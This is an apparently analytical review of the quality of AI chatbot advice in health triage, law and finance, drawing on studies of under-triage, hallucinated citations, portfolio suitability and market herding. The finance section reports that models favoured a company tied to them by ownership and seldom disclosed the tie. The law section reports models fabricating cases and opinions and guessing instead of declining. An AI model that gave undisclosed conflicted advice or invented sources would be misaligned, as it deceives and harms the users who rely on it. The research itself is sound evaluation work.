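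The study's results on suicide risk received less attention than the 52% and may be more worrying. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and less reliably when the person had a method in mind. For one patient, it appeared every time when the message contained no test results and never when it included normal ones, though these have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

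OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues investigated a version of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The original study's prompt required the chatbot to pick a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues confirmed to their reviewers that they had tried no other wording.

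Fraile Navarro and colleagues first wrote their own scenarios and gave them to five models. On an asthma case, three of the models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could answer freely. An early version of the paper concluded that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. The current version withdraws the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage errors, because a second experiment suggested the opposite.

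In that experiment they gave the 60 original vignettes to six models, varying the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately. These are the under-triage rates on the four emergency vignettes:

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | 21% | 50% |

Here, free text made the models look worse. They typically told the asthma patient to go to urgent care or the emergency department that day. The four-point scale has no option for the same day, so the two models that converted the answers into letters often recorded this advice as 24 to 48 hours. About 60% of all free-text answers were conditional, such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency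 department.

A rate like 52% therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. The failures may still have been more than a matter of scoring, since each format produced a fresh answer and the advice itself may have changed. The results also don't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies reliably, because it was not available in the team's region. In the second experiment, the team ran only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had missed 25% of emergencies on those versions, so the other models' 17% should be compared with that figure rather than with 52%.

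One result does support the original study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested all 16 versions of an asthma emergency and all 16 of a ketoacidosis emergency, both described by symptoms alone. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, but Claude Opus chose it for only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis ones. Claude Opus's choices varied most when somebody had played down the symptoms.

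After the critique, the original finding is narrower than the headline but still serious. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly chose a wait of one or two days for a worsening asthma attack. Its crisis banner was also unreliable, which the critique doesn't address. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the researchers' own institution, advises people with symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or confusion to seek care directly rather than rely only on a chatbot. That advice seems sensible whichever side is right about the rate.

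### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 models on 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, the model recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, often because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent, even when the model had recognised that the person was deteriorating badly.

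Nearly all the other errors were in the opposite direction, with 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommending more urgent care than the person needed. For cases that called for an assessment within a week, the models were right only 19.6% of the time. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. The models were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. That is easier to fix than a failure to recognise danger, but moving the lines means deciding how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one missed emergency.

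All 23 missed emergencies came with high stated confidence, but so did 95.6% of all the answers, right or wrong. Stated confidence therefore didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones in this test. Ramaswamy and colleagues found much the same with ChatGPT Health, whose stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. After they adjusted for differences between vignettes, confidence didn't predict accuracy. A chatbot's stated confidence is therefore not a good reason to trust its answer.

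The miss rate may be higher in real use than in this test, where every message contained all the relevant facts and the median length was 564 words. Few people in a crisis would write in such detail, and somebody losing touch with reality might not mention the most important symptoms. The prompt also identified the task as psychiatric triage, but this seems to have mattered less, since the models still caught 96.2% of emergencies with a more neutral prompt.

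Missing information also mattered in the other triage test. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. All of these errors were on the versions without test results, which are closer to what a patient at home could type.

### Human error and real patients

Clinicians make mistakes in triage and often disagree about the right answer. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes, any two of them chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time on average. In children's emergency care, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* reports that nurses assigned the same level as physicians for 53.1% of patients, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. This comparison holds all three to the same standard, but it treats the physicians as correct,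 which may be unfair to the nurses.

Studies with real patients are still small. In one, 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched every conversation live. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six of them.

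This is encouraging, because real patients leave things out and describe symptoms in ways that vignettes don't capture. But even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could be about 3%. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group. All the patients already had an appointment, so the study can't show what would have happened to someone who had only the chatbot.

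## How good the advice is in law

Language models are notorious among lawyers for inventing court cases. This is the best-documented failure of AI advice in law, because anyone with an internet connection can find out that a case doesn't exist, but it may not be the most harmful. Legal advice can also leave things out, as medical advice can, and omissions are much harder to see.

### Why models invent cases

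Courts in the US and England follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions to support their arguments. A US citation has a fixed form: the parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page number and a year. A model trained on legal writing learns this form well, and learns that a citation usually follows a phrase like "courts have long held". Even without a real case to cite, the model's most likely continuation is still text in the form of a citation.

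Stanford HAI reported that, in tests, older models hallucinated most often about the US Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases. Models may do better on cases that people often cite and discuss, because the training data contains more about them. A lawyer looking for support for an unusual argument therefore needs the kind of case that the data covers worst, and sometimes no such case exists.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made fabricated citations a famous problem in 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking a model for the full text of a case therefore doesn't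 show that the case is real. Confirming that requires a record the model didn't write, such as a court's own database.

In *A Typology of Typos* (2026), Sobel, Liu and Park distinguish between two requirements for a citation, that it refer to a real authority and that it describe that authority defensibly. The first takes a minute to check, but the second requires reading the case. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, a lawyer used AI to revise a brief, and the other side complained of fabricated quotations. The lawyer filed a correction, but according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), it only removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

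Bad advice about strategy is even harder to catch. Suppose a tenant is behind on the rent, and a model suggests writing to the landlord to admit the debt and offer instalments. The letter might save the tenancy, or it might become the landlord's best evidence. No one can look up in a database whether the advice is good, and the result of the case doesn't settle it either, since people sometimes lose after good advice and win after bad. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to "arguments that quietly hurt the client".

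Software can now do much of the work of checking legal citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test by inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case, 84.0% of misdescribed cases and 82.8% of errors overall. The model also found more than ten citation mistakes that human authors had missed in briefs written before language models existed. These figures don't count false alarms.

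### What the count of court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of the problem, a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. The legal-AI vendor Vaquill AI (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by late November. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

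The database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. The count leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that went unrecorded because the parties settled. The US accounted for 1,492 of the October cases, partly because its court records are more accessible. Other trackers use different rules. The barrister Matthew Lee's British list, which reached 100 in October, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). It would therefore be a mistake to compare countries by their totals.

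The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. But some of the fall is probably not real, because cases reach the database late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. At the end of 2025, the database had only about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way. Lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, though Garner, in his *ABA Journal* column on legal language, points out that no bar survey tracks this.

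The larger problem is that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there have been, so the count can't be turned into a rate. A total of 2,334 would be alarming among 10,000 such filings but negligible among ten million. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the rate of invalid citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, and found no spike. Roughly 6% of citations were invalid across all the years, including those before chatbots, so human lawyers are not a very high standard to compare models with. The lack of a spike is weak evidence that hallucinations are rare, because many could go unnoticed when the background rate is 6%. If one filing in 200 contained invented cases, and half of its citations were invented, the share of invalid citations would rise from 6% to only about 6.2%, even though 5,000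 filings in every million contained fabrications. Sobel, Liu and Park say that telling hallucinations from human error on this scale is remarkably hard. Liu and colleagues looked specifically for fabrications and found more than 1,000 filings that contained them, with the number growing each year.

### How often models guess

Retrieval should reduce invention because the model works from real documents. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did on its own, but each still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. For example, a tool can retrieve a real but irrelevant case, or misstate a case it has retrieved. The test dates from the time of GPT-4, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current products.

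More recent figures are available for the models themselves. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rates below for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis (2026) in September, and those for Claude and Gemini come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) in October. The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

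| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A rate of 59% means that the model gives false answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and declines the rest. It is not the share of all the model's answers that are false. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first gives about 24 false answers to the other 40 questions and declines 16. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about 2 false answers and declines 38. Both give the same number of correct answers, but a lawyer could use the second with far less checking.

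A newer or stronger model doesn't necessarily guess less. Carbon scored higher than Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed nearly three times as often, and OpenAI's rate fell by almost half and then rose again. A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard, at 1%.

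Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model on its AA-Omniscience test. The two companies presumably counted different things. AA-Omniscience is also a general knowledge test, so it doesn't measure how often a model with access to a case-law database would invent a precedent.

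### Hard questions and unstable answers

Models have done well for years on legal questions that have a right answer. Katz and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored about 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass in every US jurisdiction that uses it and better than roughly three-quarters of the people who sat it in February 2022. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 averaged 83% at spotting issues and 90% at applying rules to reach conclusions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports both results. Current models are much stronger. There is also some evidence that models can match experts on narrow tasks. According to *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Luo and colleagues had a model explain legal terms using earlier cases and found its performance comparable to that of human experts, though they didn't check whether rewording the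 prompt changed the results.

People often need a lawyer because the answer to a legal question is unclear. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They had a model summarise each case, change the names and give the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero.

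Gemini 1.5 gave both answers at least once on 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Claude 3.5 on 10.6%. This measure is strict, because one differing answer in 20 is enough to count a question as unstable. If a model gives the same answer 19 times out of 20, two people who ask the question have a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) of getting opposite answers. The chance rises to 42% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) if the model gives that answer only 14 times out of 20.

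A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one case, the result depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary, and each model sometimes answered that it was and sometimes that it wasn't. Since the judges had also disagreed, it seems harsh to call either answer an error. But a client who asks once sees only one of them. A good solicitor would say that the case could go either way, and would advise differently about settling as a result.

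A client could recover some of this information by asking the same question in several fresh conversations, or by asking for the other side's best case. But a consistent answer may still be wrong. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent model, yet it agreed with the court's majority only 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Gemini 1.5. The models agreed with each other far more often, on 70% to 79% of answers, so a second model's agreement would have been poor evidence of how the court would rule.

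These models are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, gave both answers on 14 of the 50 questions it was asked, even though its temperature was fixed at a setting that allows more randomness. The test also had nobody push for a particular answer, as an anxious client might.

### Results for people without a lawyer

More people in the US are suing without a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. People representing themselves brought 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Shah and Levy, of MIT and the University of Southern California, found a similar rise in records of more than 4.5 million cases. They also ran a commercial AI detector on a random sample of complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit),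 including some by lawyers. The share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

Neither study can show that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other possible causes, including household debt and reduced federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law. Debt doesn't explain the rise well, because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, and the rise came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Reduced enforcement is a better explanation for 2025, since it leaves people to bring their own cases. But the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration. According to the response, the AI detector may also be less accurate on legal text, although it flagged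 only one of 800 complaints from before 2023.

Shah and Levy then looked at how self-represented cases ended, counting only those that finished within 180 days so that older and newer cases were comparable.

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

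They conclude that outcomes have barely changed, and they leave the quality of the filings to later work. The Georgetown response interprets the same figures as a possible improvement, since losses fell and settlements rose. That interpretation is uncertain because the figures appear to include self-represented defendants as well as plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from nearly a fifth of all self-represented cases to less than a tenth. Defendants who can't answer a claim tend to lose, while plaintiffs with weak claims tend to have them dismissed, so this change could explain part of the shift from losses to dismissals.

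Cohen-Sasson compared complaints in civil rights cases and a broad category of other cases under federal statutes. He scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that models overuse and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form, those with high scores had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the rest. But judges dismissed them more often, in 61.1% of finished cases against 53.6%. Their cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered, at 47.8% against 39.0%. Plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints won 3 of 47 judgments (6.4%) and the others won 28 of 333 (8.4%), far too few wins to show a difference.

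This doesn't show that using a model made anyone's case worse. Some people write like a model without using one, and some use of models leaves no trace in the text. People with weaker claims may also be more likely to use a model, or may sue only because a model made it easy. Cohen-Sasson suggests that models are better at producing formal, citation-heavy prose than at setting out the specific facts a federal complaint needs, and that a model's answers may reinforce a plaintiff's belief that a weak claim is strong. His data can't distinguish between these explanations, and many recent cases are still open.

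When more people file, more can succeed even if the success rate stays constant. In Shah and Levy's figures, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If AI caused the whole increase, it led to about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. The people who settled probably got something they would not have got without suing, although the data doesn't show how much. The others paid up to $405 in filing fees, and courts had to handle all the cases. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the growth doesn't seem to have come mainly from the poorest people, for whom the access argument is strongest.

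## How good the advice is in finance

Investment results are a poor guide to whether the advice was good, at least for one person over a few years. A sensible recommendation to hold shares for twenty years can still lose money, and putting everything into one cryptocurrency can double the client's money despite being reckless. Regulators judge advice by whether it is suitable, meaning it fits the client's goals, finances and tolerance for loss. Tolerance for loss covers both willingness to take risks, which is for the client to state, and capacity to bear losses, which depends on facts such as age, income and savings. Good advice also has to get the tax rules right and be worth what it costs, and the adviser should disclose any interest in what the client buys.

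### Whether to repay a loan or invest

Suppose that a saver has £5,000 in the bank, owes £5,000 on a loan, and asks a chatbot whether to repay it or invest. If the loan charges 8%, repaying it saves about £400 in interest over the next year for certain. If shares return 6% a year on average, investing earns about £300 and could easily lose £1,000 in a bad year, so repaying looks clearly better. At 3%, repaying saves only £150, and investing might be reasonable for someone who can leave the money alone for ten years. Other facts that the saver didn't mention could also change the answer, even at 8%:

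| Missing fact | Probably the better choice |
|---|---|
| The £5,000 is all the saver has | Keep most of it in cash, because the next emergency would go on a credit card |
| The employer matches extra pension contributions pound for pound | Pay into the pension, where £5,000 becomes £10,000 at once |
| The lender charges £450 for early repayment and the loan ends in a year | Keep paying as agreed |

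Advice to repay a loan may be right for most people, but a chatbot that gives it without asking any questions lacks the information to determine whether it suits the particular user.

People supply few of these facts unprompted. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to assume that a language model knew nothing about them and to write the messages they would send it for financial advice. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% gave an amount in dollars.

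### How close the advice comes to the textbook

Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they took a message from a respondent in a similar position, replaced the age, income and savings with the simulated person's, and turned the model's answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. They then applied random pay changes, job losses and market returns to get the person's finances at the start of the next year.

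The advice was closer to standard economic theory than what the respondents said they did with their own money. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly everyone held shares, mostly through diversified funds, and kept a smaller proportion of their money in shares after about 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and also concluded that models can generally give suitable advice.

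This is good evidence for the advice, particularly because ordinary people wrote the messages, but it doesn't show that real people would follow the advice for decades. The advice also led people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings, and it led retired people to spend too little. A fuller prompt written by the researchers reduced these problems, so they arose partly because people had left information out of their messages. The model also recommended more shares when a message carried the label "I am a man" than when the same message was labelled as coming from a woman.

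King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compared nine language models with 190 human professionals. Each chose one of seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals. Under the most cautious model's recommendations, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation.

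Those totals are equivalent to growth of about 3.2% and 4.3% a year. A human adviser's fee of 1% a year would therefore cancel almost the whole advantage, leaving the client with about £190,300. For someone with a simple problem, free advice that is too cautious could be worth about as much as better advice at the usual price.

The comparison has some limits. The human answers date from late 2019 and early 2020 (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025, *Financial advice behavior*, an earlier draft of the study). They came from private bankers, more than a third of whose clients had over $30 million, so they may not be the right standard for a saver with £5,000. The totals also depend on assumed returns. The £189,100 is the worst case among the models. One version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall pattern of human recommendations, and some newer models recommended more risk than the professionals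 did.

### Whether the advice fits the person

A model can recommend a reasonable-looking portfolio while ignoring most of what the client said. To test for this, Ross and Lo (*One Size Fits None*, 2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. They asked four GPT models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products, then measured which characteristics best predicted the result. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The weight was spread more evenly for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four. Web search improved diversification, but it led three of the four models to give different clients more similar portfolios.

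Relying so heavily on one answer is risky because people's answers change. When a US survey asked the same people about their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009, 41% chose a different answer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of these households. They asked for advice once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, changing nothing else. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model, which is £12,000 to £17,500 for a client with £50,000. Repeating an identical prompt changed the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

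Some of the people may really have changed their minds, especially after the crash of 2008. But a smaller survey that asked people again after six months without a crisis produced swings of similar size. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how far the advice should move using the formula

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers predicted by the other facts about the household (0.21). This gives λ = 0.33, so a one-step change in the answer is evidence of only about a third of a step in the person's real attitude. By this standard, the models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have. The estimate depends on several assumptions, including that each model's response to an answer described as "very reliable" can be used as its standard for how much attitude should affect advice.

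Human advisers also respond to stated risk tolerance, and Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that models do worse. They found that simply warning the models that a client's answer was unreliable worked poorly, because clients who wanted no risk at all were then advised to hold 22% stocks instead of 4%. Asking the client why the answer had changed worked much better. In a scripted test, that one question cut the unwanted swing from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully when the client confirmed a real change. Real clients would presumably give less clear replies than the scripted ones.

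Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested longer interviews in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, in which 64 people played investors and talked to a model. The model often matched human advisers at finding out what participants wanted, but it struggled when their wishes conflicted, and when it got their preferences wrong it could steer them towards unsuitable investments. Participants were more satisfied with a version that had an extroverted personality, although its advice was worse, so customer satisfaction is a poor measure of whether advice is suitable.

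Irrelevant details can also affect advice. In an experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing an unrelated image. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. They barely changed the models' stated probability that the risky asset was good, so a client who checked only that probability would have missed the effect.

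### Errors about tax and regulation

The consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. According to Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*, ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Which? also found that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and that ChatGPT sent people to a pensions service that no longer exists. The chatbots tended to give American answers unless the question mentioned the UK.

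Raconteur reports that the comparison site PsyFi Money found a more dangerous error. When asked for the safest way for a beginner to buy cryptocurrency, Claude wrongly described the exchange Binance as registered with the FCA.

These tests used few questions, and the Which? investigation dates from 2025, so they don't give a reliable error rate for current models. TechRound reports overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, but these cover travel and other subjects as well as money. The errors do show that savers should check tax allowances, which take a minute to look up on a government website, and use the FCA's register to confirm that a firm has permission to operate.

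Lucy Castledine, the FCA's director of consumer investments, said that AI can help people research companies, understand jargon and explore options before they decide, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. But the regulator stressed that it doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, though 44% of the young investors it surveyed wrongly thought it did. Tools designed to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. FCA board member Jessica Rusu acknowledged in October that the line between the two is getting harder to draw, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA has also urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer.

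### Loyalty and disclosure

In *FINTRUST*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models put the client first, using a benchmark of 15,680 items covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency and the ability to draw conclusions from company reports. The eleven models included GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and three models specialised in finance. The models did well on some tasks, such as answering questions with spelling mistakes or missing words. But when the researchers removed the figures needed to answer a question, they gave a confident answer 16% to 38% of the time.

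The test of loyalty paired a company whose share price rose with one whose price fell. The models had to choose between them using recent prices and social media posts. A system prompt linked the model to one of the companies through ownership, and some versions also required transparency. Most models chose the weaker company more often when the prompt linked them to it. They rarely mentioned the link in their reasoning, at rates from 0.5% to 14%. Requiring transparency made the choices worse. Hu and colleagues concluded that all eleven models fell short on fiduciary alignment, meaning loyalty to the client, and on disclosure.

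Predicting which of two companies will be the better investment next month is an odd test of an adviser, since a good one would usually refuse. However, a model gives biased advice if its answer changes when only the ownership changes, whichever company is really the better investment. The low disclosure rates are harder to interpret, because the models were asked to choose between two options and had little reason to write a disclosure.

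All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier. Bakshi and colleagues tested much newer ones, but only on portfolio recommendations, so their results don't show whether disclosure has improved. Disclosure would matter because models do name products. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, 7% of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned Vanguard investments, though fewer than 3% of people had named any specific investment. Nothing suggests that Vanguard paid for this, but an operator that sells its own funds could want the model to mention them.

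### When everyone gets the same recommendation

Financial advice can suit each client separately and still harm them when they all follow it at once. If a million savers sell the same fund on the same afternoon, its price falls, and people who have never used a chatbot lose money too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Bank is now running simulations that focus on this herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

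Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They set aside the part of each trade that moved the price towards the asset's true value and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining behaviour was, whether or not they came from the same company. Adding more traders therefore steadies their average only up to a point, just as nine models judging the same sentences amounted to about two independent votes. One trader's remaining behaviour had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many traders there were. The average of a million such traders would still fluctuate about 69% as much as a single trader (the square root of 0.010 / 0.021), compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

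Models that behave similarly can be useful when the information they share is right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices stayed closer to the true value as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave all the models commentary that understated the true value by 25% to 30%. When only models were trading, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

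Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that managed investments for many clients. Because a few companies' models served almost everyone, the clients' views were only as diverse as those of about two independent investors. This caused crowding into particular shares, but the market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut risk when prices became volatile or losses mounted. Varying the rules, spreading trades over time and adding a brake on simultaneous selling reduced the worst sell-offs by 63%, while spreading clients across more AI companies made almost no difference. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

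Some evidence also counters the worry about herding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies it reviewed had measured herding by AI agents in a live market, so the size of the risk is still unknown. The risk is probably small while people take time to consider a chatbot's answer and then buy a diversified fund themselves. If Kohli's simulation is right, the risk will grow as people let agents sell for them automatically.

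## What people do with the advice they get

A model that can answer correctly may still fail to help if the person leaves something important out of the question or doesn't act on the reply. Researchers have to watch people use the model to detect these problems, because giving it a complete case and grading its answer misses both.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 UK adults recruited online between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and imagined being the patient at home. They then chose the health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right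 service for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

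| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

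Compared with people who had a model, people in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that just under half of them did. The groups with a model chose the right service about as often as the control group. Most people in every group chose the wrong service and tended to choose one that was not urgent enough.

The fall in correctly identified conditions, from an average of 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for participants using them, probably overstates the problem. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more than that when they worked alone, their longer lists explain part of the gap. The choice of service matters more to a patient, and its accuracy fell less, from an average of 56.3% to under 44.2%. For Llama 3, this smaller fall could have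 been due to chance.

### Where the information was lost

On average, the models in the table named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they relied on what a user told them. After these conversations, users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models had.

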